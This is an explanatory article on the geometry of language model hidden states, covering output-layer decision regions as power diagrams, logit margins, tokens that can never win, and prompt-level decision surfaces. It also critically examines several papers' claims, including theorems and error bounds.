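# Measuring decision boundaries and representation collapse in language models: what geometry can and cannot show

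## How a language model turns text into points and picks the next token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The network turns each piece of the input into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and uses arithmetic to change that vector step by step until it yields the probabilities. Just as three numbers can mark a point in a room, three thousand can mark a point in a space that nobody can picture but where the rules of geometry still hold. Researchers measure the shapes these points form, hoping to learn how a model arrives at its output, though they disagree about how much they can learn this way. They look for decision boundaries, where the output switches from one option to another, and representation collapse, where the vectors lose their variety.

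### One prompt, from text to token

This section traces the prompt "Four months after June is" through a decoder-only transformer, the design that the GPT, Llama and Qwen models share. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole computation in one notation, and the account below mostly follows it.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. This prompt probably becomes five tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with public weights and a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, a table of learned numbers. In gpt-oss, each row has 2,880 numbers.

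The row is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position, to which every layer adds its output. The value at one position after one layer is a hidden state (many papers say "representation" or "activation" for the same thing). Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, write the update as

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \Delta\text{attn}^{(\ell)} + \Delta\text{mlp}^{(\ell)}$$

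where $\ell$ counts the layers and the two added terms come from the layer's two parts.

Attention supplies the first term. At the position of "is", each attention head compares a vector computed from that position with vectors computed from the same position and all earlier ones. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of information from those positions. Information about "Four" and "June" reaches the position of "is", where the model must produce the answer, only through attention. The feed-forward block supplies the second term. It works on each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function, and multiplying by a second matrix. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 such layers, and the smaller one has 24.

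Current models also rescale the vector before each block, and once more after the last layer. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, which places every vector on a sphere. Llama 2 and gpt-oss use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Learned factors then scale the individual entries. Doubling the length of the last hidden state therefore leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. Because only the vector's direction affects the output, a geometric measurement that depends on its length at that point can change greatly while every output stays the same.

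After the last rescaling comes the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* gives the rule for a single token: its score, or logit, is the product of the last state with that token's own vector. (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) lays the matrix on its side, so that the vector is a column.) With $u_w$ for the row of token $w$ and $h$ for the rescaled state,

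$$z_w = u_w \cdot h .$$

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}} .$$

Suppose "October" has a logit of 12, "September" 10 and "November" 7, and every other token is far below. The probabilities are about 88, 12 and 0.6 percent. Adding five to every logit would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use this property to compress models. They subtract the same vector from every row of the unembedding matrix, which leaves the predictions exactly the same. The distances between rows also stay the same, but the angles between them generally change.

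The program that runs the model then either takes the token with the highest probability or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the prompt and repeats the procedure.

### What geometry means in thousands of dimensions

A hidden state in gpt-oss is a list of 2,880 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. The seven models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) have vectors of between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers, and Kadav and colleagues list 7,168 for DeepSeek-V3. Vocabularies are far larger. Qwen3.5 4B has 248,320 output rows but only 2,560 dimensions, or 97 rows per dimension, so tokens cannot each have their own axis.

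Distance is the familiar straight-line distance: subtract one vector from the other, square the entries, add them up and take the root. The angle between two vectors usually appears as its cosine,

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Intuition from three dimensions fails here. Two directions drawn at random in 2,880 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so near-right angles are what chance delivers. Ma and Wolfinger give a case where this caught researchers out. Earlier work had reported that related concepts sit at right angles and form regular solids in a model's space, and Golechha and colleagues then found the same structures for random, meaningless sets of concepts.

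Variance measures how widely a cloud of points spreads around its mean. In many dimensions, a cloud can be wide in some directions and thin in others, like a pancake. Researchers therefore compute the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix, each of which gives the variance along one principal axis. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the eigenvalues fall off sharply, most of the variation lies in a few directions.

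A hyperplane is a flat surface that divides a space in two and has one dimension fewer than that space, such as a line in a plane or a plane in a room. The points at which "October" and "September" score equally satisfy $(u_{\text{Oct}} - u_{\text{Sep}}) \cdot h = 0$, so they form a hyperplane, with the states that favour "October" on one side. Researchers also use hyperplanes in linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on hidden states to read out a property. Training a probe to detect whether a sentence is in French, for example, means finding a hyperplane with the French sentences on one side.

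The decision region of a token is the set of final states for which that token scores highest, and the decision boundary is the set of states where two tokens tie for the highest score. The word "decision" does not imply deliberation. At the output layer, the regions have flat sides that anyone with the weights can calculate. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the boundary as the set of inputs for which two outputs tie for the highest probability. The logit margin is the top logit minus the second, which is 2 in the example above.

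Representation collapse refers to several phenomena in which hidden states become too alike or fill too few dimensions. These phenomena have different formulas, and a model can show one without the others.

### Why anyone measures this

Robustness is the oldest reason to measure decision boundaries. If a state lies close to a boundary, a small shift can change the output. Liang and colleagues note that attackers fooled earlier neural classifiers by altering inputs just enough to move them across a nearby boundary, and that training against such attacks smoothed the boundaries.

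Developers also want to diagnose training while it runs. They usually track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, but it falls almost steadily and is therefore a poor guide to what is changing inside the model. Li and colleagues examined saved stages of the OLMo and Pythia models and found that the effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions in use, collapsed early, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again.

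In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) study how a model reaches an answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open-weight models and estimated how many coordinates were needed to describe the hidden states locally at each layer. The estimate typically rose, peaked and fell. In most of the models, the peak was near the layer where a confident answer first became readable, and they interpret the peak as a marker of commitment to an answer.

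### Three questions that run together

Papers on this subject often fail to distinguish three claims about a quantity: that it can be computed, that it tracks behaviour (when it changes, the model's answers change too), and that it explains how the model computes. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and it is easy to mistake evidence for an earlier claim for evidence for a later one.

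In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B 1,074 month-arithmetic questions, such as what month comes four months after June, with gaps of up to 95 months. The model answered every question correctly when the sum stayed within the year, as June plus four does, but only 36.3% of all the questions. Earlier work had found that the model represents the numbers involved as points on circles. On a circle of period five, for instance, 3 and 8 belong at the same point. These circles can be measured, and they are blurry in the untrained model.

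The team then trained a small set of added weights only to pull the hidden states towards perfect circles, without scoring the model's answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from ordinary training on correct answers, which also sharpened the circles. The sharpness of the circles can therefore be computed, and it tracks the model's behaviour. These results might suggest that blurry circles caused the mistakes.

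The next experiment contradicts that conclusion. When Todd and colleagues copied the sharpened circles into the original model and left the rest of its hidden states unchanged, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the same number of random directions had just as little effect. But copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training towards better circles had evidently also changed something else that the improvement depended on.

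A linear probe can also recover a quantity accurately when the model doesn't store it along a straight line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of the characters in a line of text. A linear probe recovered the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the count runs along a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions.

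### Three views of what geometry shows

On the first view, geometry is informative on its own. Given the weights, the last hidden state fixes the next-token probabilities, so its position relative to the boundaries is a fact about the output. Ma and Wolfinger derive the regions mathematically from the unembedding matrix, without estimating anything. Measures of spread are less exact, but Li and colleagues found the same sequence of phases in two families of models and at several sizes, which the loss curve would not have shown. People can hold this view without believing that effective rank explains a computation, because a measurement can be useful before anyone knows the cause of what it measures.

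The second view is that activation geometry, studied alone, misleads. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue this in the essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, the patterns that describe a cloud of hidden states well, from features of the model, the patterns that its later computations use. The two can differ because hidden states are transformed data, and data have structure of their own. Suppose every input to a small network lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two coordinates as unrelated. Anyone who plots the activations will find the curve but learn nothing from it about what the network does. People who hold this view accept that the pattern is real, but they want the analysis to include information about how the model uses its activations before anyone settles on a description.

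The third view accepts much of that criticism but still uses geometry, provided researchers connect it to the model's own readout and to interventions, which are deliberate changes to hidden states or weights that test whether the output changes. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, call the target "mechanistic geometry", meaning structure directly tied to causal control over the prediction. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, also used the months as a test case. They found that the average hidden states for the twelve answers lie on a closed curve, and so do the model's output probabilities. Distances along the first curve correlated with distances along the second at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for straight-line distances between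 the hidden states. When they moved the hidden state from one month to another along the curve, probability passed through the months in order, but moving it in a straight line made probability jump between months that are not neighbours. This is stronger evidence than a plot, but it takes more work to obtain, and it comes from tasks in which researchers knew what shape to look for. Gurnee and colleagues, whose character-counting study takes the same approach, concede that it is straightforward for known continuous variables but hard to carry out correctly for more complex concepts.

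## The case for exact boundaries at the output layer

The view that geometry is informative on its own has the strongest support at the last step of the computation. At that point, a single vector determines the top-scoring token, because the only remaining operations are multiplying it by the output weights and comparing the resulting scores.

Write $w_j$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $j$, $h$ for the last hidden state after rescaling, and $b_j$ for a bias, a constant that some models add to a token's logit and most current ones leave out. Token $j$ wins, meaning that it has the highest logit, when

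$$(w_j - w_k)\cdot h > b_k - b_j \quad \text{for every other token } k.$$

Each of these conditions holds on one side of a hyperplane. The region of token $j$ is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is a convex polyhedron, and each of its faces lies on one of the hyperplanes. Because the region is convex, if two states both yield "October", so does every state on the straight line between them. The 248,320 tokens of Qwen3.5 4B form about 31 billion pairs, each with its own hyperplane, but finding the region that contains a given state takes only one pass over the logits.

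Without biases, doubling $h$ doubles every logit and leaves their ranking unchanged. Each region is a cone that extends from the origin to infinity. Biases shift the hyperplanes off the origin, so some regions can be bounded.

### A worked example in two dimensions

For a vocabulary of four tokens with vectors A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2), C = (−2, −2) and D = (0.2, 0.2), no biases, and the state $h$ = (1, 0.5), the logits are 2, 1, −3 and 0.3. Token A therefore ranks first, with a logit margin of 1.

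That margin is a difference between scores, and turning it into a distance takes one more step. The straight-line distance from $h$ to the edge of the winning region is

$$d = \min_{k \neq j} \frac{z_j - z_k}{\|w_j - w_k\|},$$

where $z_j$ is the winner's logit. For B this gives $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.354, and the other two tokens give larger values. The nearest boundary point is (0.75, 0.75), where A and B both score 1.5.

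The runner-up is not always the token behind the nearest boundary. If A and $h$ stay the same but the other tokens are replaced with (1, 0) and (−2, 3), then (1, 0) scores 1 and (−2, 3) scores −0.5, yet the boundary with (1, 0) is one unit away and the boundary with (−2, 3) is only half a unit away. When two token vectors are far apart, a small change in $h$ can change the difference between their logits a lot, so even a large difference can be closed over a short distance.

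If the margin is $m$, the top token is $e^m$ times as likely as the second, so a margin of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely. The top token's own probability also depends on the logits of the other tokens. With a margin of 1 it can be at most 73 percent, and in the four-token example it is 64 percent. Euclidean distance has the further drawback that it depends on units. Multiplying every state by ten and dividing every token vector by ten leaves all logits unchanged but makes every distance ten times as large. The margin is therefore safer for comparing different models.

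### Why the regions form a power diagram

A Voronoi diagram assigns every point to the nearest of a set of centres, as a map might assign each house to the nearest post office. A power diagram, also called a Laguerre-Voronoi diagram, gives each centre $c_j$ a weight $\nu_j$ as well, and assigns a point to the centre with the smallest value of $\|h-c_j\|^2-\nu_j$. Ma and Wolfinger prove that the output layer of a language model divides its space in this way, with

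$$c_j = \tfrac{1}{2}w_j, \qquad \nu_j = b_j + \tfrac{1}{4}\|w_j\|^2 .$$

Multiplying out the square is enough to check it:

$$\|h-\tfrac12 w_j\|^2 - b_j - \tfrac14\|w_j\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - (w_j\cdot h + b_j).$$

The term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every token, so the token with the smallest weighted distance has the highest logit. Ma and Wolfinger credit Balestriero and colleagues with finding the same structure in other deep networks in 2019.

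Without biases, each token corresponds to a sphere whose diameter is the token's vector, drawn from the origin. A longer vector gives a bigger sphere, which favours the token. A plain Voronoi diagram doesn't account for this advantage. Take two tokens with vectors (3, 0) and (1, 0.5), and again $h$ = (1, 0.5). The state sits exactly on the second token's vector and 2.06 units from the first, so a nearest-token rule picks the second. The logits are 3 and 1.25, so the model picks the first. The weighted distances are −1.75 and 0, and the smaller one belongs to the first token, which matches the model's choice.

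This matters for the theory in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) that hidden states lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that the tokens divide this surface into Voronoi regions. Mabrok's derivation of the plain Voronoi form correctly assumes that all token vectors have the same length, but the formal definition that follows requires only that the model have no biases and use the same vectors for input and output. The two-token example can meet both of these requirements, and the nearest-token rule still fails.

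How often it would fail in a real model depends on how much the vector lengths vary. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports that the lengths are roughly normally distributed in the Pythia models. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds of Large Language Models* (Brett, 2026) reports a variation below 5 percent for Qwen3.5 4B. If the vectors had a length of about one, a 5 percent spread would typically shift the comparison between two tokens by about 0.07 logits. That is enough to reverse a close comparison but too little to change most others, though the shift grows with the square of the length. The margins that Mabrok and Brett report are computed directly from the logits, so this fault does not affect them.

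The choice of centres is partly a matter of convention. Putting them at $w_j$ with weights $\|w_j\|^2 + 2b_j$ produces exactly the same regions, so the theorem alone does not justify reading meaning into where a centre lies. Ma and Wolfinger try to justify such a reading with a "domination score", $\nu_j - \nu_k - \|c_j - c_k\|^2$. They state that when the score is positive, the region of token $k$ lies inside the region of token $j$, as "dog" might lie inside "animal". But by definition, the regions of a partition do not overlap, so one can contain another only if the inner one is empty.

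The score equals the lead of token $j$ over token $k$ at one point, the centre of $k$, and the proof wrongly extends that lead to the whole region. In the two-token example, (3, 0) dominates (1, 0.5) with a score of 0.875, but at $h$ = (0, 1) the second token wins by 0.5 to 0. The score may still pick up something about word meaning, though containment of regions can't be the reason. After subtracting a random baseline, Ma and Wolfinger used it to recover which words belong to the categories animal, plant, event and cognition. They were right 59 to 88 percent of the time in the model Phi-2, against about 51 percent for a random control, and 45 to 92 percent of the time in the much smaller Pythia-70M.

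### Tokens that can never win

In the four-token example, token D, at (0.2, 0.2), lies inside the triangle that A, B and C form. This triangle is the convex hull of the vocabulary, the smallest convex shape that contains every token vector. D is a weighted average of the corners, with weights of about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.27, so its logit is always the same weighted average of their logits. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no hidden state makes D the top token. The model can still output D when it samples at random. For example, D has a probability of about 12 percent at $h$ = (1, 0.5).

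In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved this for language models and gave the example of "the United States of America". If the vector for "America" lay inside the hull, no context could give the word a high probability, not even "the United States of". They then looked for such words in small recurrent models, an older design than the transformer. In one of these, the number of interior words fell from 6,155 with 50-dimensional vectors to 2,064 with 200-dimensional ones. The counts are rough because the search was approximate and the researchers tuned it to label at least 1,000 words as interior. Even so, in the 200-dimensional model, the 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities had an average peak of 0.1 percent on the training text, compared with 99 percent for the corresponding words outside the interior set.

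Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) introduced an exact test in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. For a given token, they use linear programming either to find a state that satisfies all the inequalities at once or to prove that none exists. Because this is slow for a whole vocabulary, they first run a quick search. It starts from the token's own vector and, as long as another token scores highest, reflects the point across the boundary between that token and the given one.

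In seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, every token could receive the highest score, and the quick search averaged fewer than 1.2 steps per token. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never receive the highest score. All 13 came from one family with 512 dimensions and bias terms, and the affected tokens were mostly stray characters and fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) repeated the test on two more transformers and found no such tokens.

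The number of dimensions explains much of this. Vectors in many dimensions tend to be nearly at right angles to each other, so a state that points along a token's own vector gives that token a high logit and leaves most others near zero. Grivas and colleagues expect no unwinnable tokens among 10,000 random vectors in more than about 30 dimensions. Trained vectors are not random, and the tested models are old, but the same test works on any current model whose weights are public. For an ordinary language model, the hull argument is mathematically sound but has little bearing on what the model outputs.

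### Which states the model can reach

The partition covers the whole space, but the model's states occupy only a thin part of it. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the outputs of both LayerNorm and RMSNorm always lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) extends this to the logits, which lie on an ellipse in the much larger space of scores. A token's region therefore affects the output only where it meets the ellipsoid of possible states.

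With RMSNorm and no biases, restricting states to the ellipsoid doesn't stop any token from winning. The ellipsoid surrounds the origin and every region is a cone that starts there, so each cone passes through the surface. With a bias, a token's region may not reach the surface. If token D has a bias of 0.5, it wins in a small triangle around the origin, whose farthest corner is 0.51 units away. But RMSNorm in two dimensions, before its learned scaling, places every state 1.41 units from the origin, so D still never wins even though it now has a region. LayerNorm usually adds a learned shift after rescaling, which has the same effect as a bias, so the problem can arise even in models whose output layer has no biases. Grivas and colleagues allowed for this problem by searching only among states with every coordinate between −100 and 100, which is looser than the true constraint.

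Normalisation also affects distances, because the shortest line from a state to a boundary generally leaves the surface that normalised states lie on. In the four-token example, $h$ has to move 0.360 units along a circle around the origin to reach the boundary, compared with 0.354 in a straight line. The straight-line distance is a lower limit on how far a reachable state has to move.

The regions determine the model's output only under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If the program samples at random instead, crossing a boundary might change two tokens' probabilities from 50.1 and 49.9 percent to 49.9 and 50.1, which nobody reading the output would notice. Each region also belongs to a single token, so a boundary need not separate two answers. "Paris" with and without a leading space are separate tokens with separate regions. Ma and Wolfinger, who define a concept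 as one such region, use this pair as an example and call both tokens factually correct. The derivation covers only the last hidden state, although Ma and Wolfinger, like Brett, apply the output regions to earlier layers by other means.

### How close real states lie to a boundary

Mabrok measured logit margins in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 hidden states per layer from Wikipedia passages. Brett measured them at 256,577 positions from the same text collection, using the version of the newer Qwen3.5 4B without instruction training.

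| Model | Measured by | Median margin | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | Mabrok | 0.487 | 0.041 | 1.484 | 51.2% |
| OPT-125M | Mabrok | 0.536 | 0.050 | 1.701 | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M | Mabrok | 0.507 | 0.048 | 1.651 | 49.4% |
| Pythia-1B | Mabrok | 0.555 | 0.047 | 1.706 | 44.7% |
| OPT-1.3B | Mabrok | 0.641 | 0.055 | 1.703 | 39.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Mabrok | 0.586 | 0.047 | 1.756 | 43.2% |
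| Qwen3.5 4B | Brett | 1.030 | 0.065 | 6.153 | 30.0% |

At the median position in Qwen3.5 4B, the top token is 2.8 times as likely as the second. Brett attributes the wider margins to the model's size, which fits the smaller rise with size among Mabrok's six models. But at the 95th percentile, the top token is about 470 times as likely as the second in Brett's model and four to six times as likely in Mabrok's, which makes a simple comparison doubtful. The margin also follows entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, more closely in Brett's study (rank correlation −0.65) than in Mabrok's (−0.16 to −0.23). The studies used different vocabularies, architectures and samples of text, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from size.

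Within one model, the margin is a good guide to whether the top token is correct. When Brett sorted the positions by margin, Qwen's top token matched the actual next token 21.6 percent of the time for margins below 0.5, 46.6 percent for margins between 1 and 2, and 99.3 percent for margins above 5. Some such pattern is expected, because training rewards a model for giving high probability to tokens that do come next. Still, the margin can be computed without knowing the right answer, and it separates guesses from near-certain predictions. It does not explain why a state lies where it does.

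Brett also found a fault in the measurement that could easily mislead others. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing only about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 4 and 8, for example, it can represent only multiples of 1/32. Subtracting two logits rounded this way gives a margin on a coarse grid, so the 256,577 margins took only 223 distinct values. Brett then converted the stored hidden states to the finer float32 format and repeated only the last multiplication, which gave 238,399 distinct values.

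The repair recovers the geometry of the stored states, though the layers before them still ran in bfloat16. Rounding also limits how exact the boundaries are in practice. One position in twenty has a margin below 0.065, about two steps of the bfloat16 grid for logits between 4 and 8. At margins this small, rounding can make the program output a different token from the one the formula gives.

### The expressibility gap and its straight line

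Mabrok uses margins to argue for something larger. The "expressibility gap" at a threshold $\varepsilon$ is the part of the manifold where the margin is below $\varepsilon$, and $\eta(\varepsilon)$ is its share of the manifold's total volume. On Mabrok's interpretation, these are meanings that the vocabulary cannot express with confidence. A theorem then gives, for small $\varepsilon$,

$$\eta(\varepsilon) = \alpha\,\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

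so that halving the threshold halves the gap. The constant $\alpha$ grows with the total area of the boundaries and shrinks as the margin rises more steeply on either side of them. The theorem assumes a smooth, compact manifold of at least two dimensions, smooth boundary pieces, and a margin that rises from each boundary at no less than some fixed rate.

To test the law, Mabrok plotted the share of positions with a margin below $\varepsilon$ against $\varepsilon$ on log-log axes, where proportionality gives a straight line of slope 1. The six slopes ranged from 0.873 to 1.117, with $R^2$ of at least 0.986. For Qwen3.5 4B, Brett obtained a slope of 0.957 ($R^2 = 0.927$) from the bfloat16 margins and 0.912 ($R^2 = 0.9997$) from the float32 margins.

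The float32 result, which Brett calls the strongest confirmation of the theorem so far, is weak evidence for a manifold because the plotted curve is just the cumulative distribution of the margins. If margins have a probability density $f$ that is continuous near zero, with $f(0)$ positive and finite, then the share of margins below a small $\varepsilon$ is approximately $f(0)\,\varepsilon$. This is the linear law, and deriving it requires no assumptions about a surface, a dimension or meaning.

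An exponential distribution with a rate of 0.762, Brett's estimate of $\alpha$, comes close to Brett's measurements. It puts 5 percent of margins below 0.067, where Brett measured 0.065, and 32 percent below 0.5, where Brett measured 30 percent. Its average log-log slope between thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5 is about 0.95. The law would fail if the density of margins vanished or became infinite at zero, so the test rules out those cases, but a manifold is only one of many ways to pass it.

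Brett also gets the sign of the slope effect wrong: a positive second-order term would push the slope above 1, not below it. A slope below 1 fits a density that falls as the margin grows, as the exponential density does. Three of Mabrok's six models, GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, have slopes above 1, although Brett says the term pulled all six below 1.

The studies also don't measure the quantity in the theorem. The theorem concerns volume on the manifold, whereas both studies count positions in a text, which gives more weight to states that occur often. Brett acknowledges this and treats the result as a property of the sampled states. Evidence for a low-dimensional surface has to come from other measurements, such as Mabrok's estimates of intrinsic dimension, which peaked at 19 to 22 in models whose hidden states have 768 to 2,048 coordinates.

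## Extending boundaries to prompts and whole answers

The regions at the output layer determine which token scores highest, but most answers take many tokens, and the most likely answer does not always start with the most likely first token. Suppose a model is completing the name of a city and gives "New" a probability of 60 percent and "Los" 40 percent. After "New" it gives "York" 55 percent and "Delhi" 45 percent, and after "Los" it gives "Angeles" 90 percent and "Alamos" 10 percent. Greedy decoding produces "New York", even though the full answer "Los Angeles" has a higher probability, at 36 percent compared with 33 percent.

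A language model has too many possible answers to check them all. Liang and colleagues give the example of a Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a maximum sequence length of 32,768 tokens. The number of possible sequences has about 170,000 digits.

Researchers can move a hidden state smoothly until two tokens tie, but they can't do this with a prompt because it is a string of tokens. There is no prompt halfway between "after June" and "after July", for example. If the boundary is defined as the set of prompts where two answers tie exactly, it may be empty. To get around this, researchers have either scored every prompt by how close its top two answers are, or chosen a set of prompts in which each has obvious neighbours and looked for neighbours that get different answers.

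### A height for every prompt

Liang and colleagues take the first route with the Decision Potential Surface, which gives each prompt $x$ the height

$$\Phi(x) = \bigl(\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x)\bigr)^2,$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the likeliest and second-likeliest whole outputs. The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm is natural, so the gap inside the brackets is in nats. For outputs of a single token, the gap is just the logit margin. In the city example it is 0.087 nats, and the height is 0.0076.

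The boundary is the set of prompts with height zero. Liang and colleagues present this as a theorem, though it follows directly from the definition. Prompts at height $\varepsilon$ form a contour line where the gap is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ nats.

Searching all possible outputs for the two most likely is infeasible, so the method samples $K$ outputs from the model, computes the probability of each, and uses the two most likely. To see how large $K$ must be, the team treated the estimate from 20,000 samples as the reference. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 with 90 percent confidence and below 256 with 99 percent confidence.

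These errors are in squared nats. If the reference height is zero, an error of 64 means an estimated gap of 8 nats, so a prompt exactly on the boundary could appear to have a top output about 3,000 times as likely as the runner-up. Far from the boundary, the same error matters much less. With a true gap of 20 nats, it shifts the estimate by less than 2 nats. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the boundary, which is what the method is meant to find.

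### Where the error bounds break down

The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta-2\varepsilon_{\text{tail}}$, the error is at most

$$2R_K^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2K}} .$$

Here $R_K$ is the gap in nats between the most and least likely outputs in the sample, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tail}}$ is meant to cover the chance of missing the top output. The theorem also assumes that the true gap between the top two outputs is no larger than $R_K$. Its proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average can be from the true average. But the method needs the two largest values in the sample, and the inequality does not apply to those. The proof also treats the second most likely output as no harder to sample than the top one, although it is less likely by definition.

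The bound can fail, as a small example shows. Suppose the top output has a probability of 0.5, the second $10^{-4}$, and tens of millions of others $10^{-8}$ each. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain the top output but has a 90 percent chance of missing the second. If it misses the second, the estimated gap is 17.7 nats instead of 8.5, and the height is wrong by about 242. With $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem's bound on this error is only 29.

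Liang and colleagues also prove a second bound, and this one is sound. If the sample contains the top output and at least one output within $\eta$ nats of the true runner-up, the error is at most $\eta(2\Delta+\eta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap. The number of samples needed depends on how likely those outputs are, and nobody knows the runner-up's probability before finding it. In the example, finding the exact runner-up with 95 percent confidence takes about 37,000 samples by this bound.

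The team used nucleus sampling at 0.9, which keeps, at each step, only the smallest set of top tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability. If a single token holds more than that at every step, all the samples are identical and there is no second output to compare. Temperature, which divides the logits by a constant before softmax, can move the boundary between sequences because softmax rescales the probabilities separately after each prefix. Liang and colleagues argue that temperature leaves the boundary where it is, but that is true only for single tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, "New York" rises to 41 percent and "Los Angeles" falls to 30, so the most likely answer changes.

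The reported convergence is hard to interpret because the reference is itself an estimate. In a test of five Pythia models, the error relative to a 2,500-sample reference was between 65 and 106 with 750 samples and below $10^{-13}$ with 1,000. If the error were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, $K$, it would have fallen by only 13 percent. Presumably, the estimates from 1,000 and 2,500 samples used the same two outputs, but there could be likelier outputs that neither sample contained.

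Longer outputs are harder to measure because even the most likely sequence has a very low probability. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote outputs averaging 7,505 tokens, the top sequence had a mean probability of $5.86\times10^{-13}$, or about one in 1.7 trillion draws. This mean overstates the typical probability. Tokens in these outputs had an average probability of 0.967, and a sequence of 7,505 such tokens has a probability of at most about $10^{-109}$, so a few much likelier outputs must account for the mean. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with length and recommend shorter windows or single tokens for long text.

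### What the pictures show about alignment and unlearning

Liang and colleagues used the surface to compare models before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They estimated heights for harmful prompts from AdvBench, using 2,500 samples per prompt. The aligned models had lower, flatter surfaces, which they interpret as broad basins that favour refusal.

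The definition doesn't support this interpretation. A low height means that the top two outputs are about equally likely, and both might be refusals in slightly different words. In a separate check, the team measured how much the top two outputs differed. When the height was below 0.1, the average edit distance was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for all heights below 10. Close to the boundary, then, the two candidates tend to be more alike. Many of these boundaries probably separate two phrasings of one answer. (Liang and colleagues describe the lowest heights as the most confident cases, which reverses their own definition.)

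The second case study concerns unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The team made Llama-2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. In some runs, they also continued training it on Wikipedia text to preserve its other abilities. The surface became jagged even in areas unrelated to the books, but the damage was much smaller in the runs that included Wikipedia text.

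Whether a surface looks "smooth" or "jagged" depends on which points are neighbours, and here the drawing method determines the neighbours. Liang and colleagues took the last hidden state of each prompt, used a program called UMAP to place the prompts on a flat map, and filled the space between them by interpolation. One version of the interpolation produced negative heights, which are impossible because the height is a squared number. They point out that the heights at the actual prompts don't depend on the map, and that three kinds of interpolation gave similar pictures. That is a fair defence of the heights, but all three kinds used the same map, so it doesn't establish that prompts drawn side by side are close for the model.

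### Mapping a boundary cell by cell

A boundary is much easier to map when the model can give only two answers and the prompts differ only in two numbers. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) built such a test in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. Their prompt lists pairs of numbers with labels, such as "64 24" with the label "Bar", and asks for the label of a new pair. The model has to work out the rule from the examples, which is called in-context learning. Asking about every cell of a 50 by 50 grid takes 2,500 queries and produces a complete map.

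Six models, from a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, were given 128 examples from two groups that a straight line could separate. When their predicted labels were mapped across a grid of points, all six had ragged boundaries, with patches of one label inside the region of the other. Standard classifiers produced smooth boundaries on such a task. The models' accuracy on new test points was still often high, and it rose with the number of examples while the boundaries stayed ragged. Accuracy can be high despite ragged boundaries because the test points came from the same clusters as the examples, whereas the grid also covers the empty areas around them.

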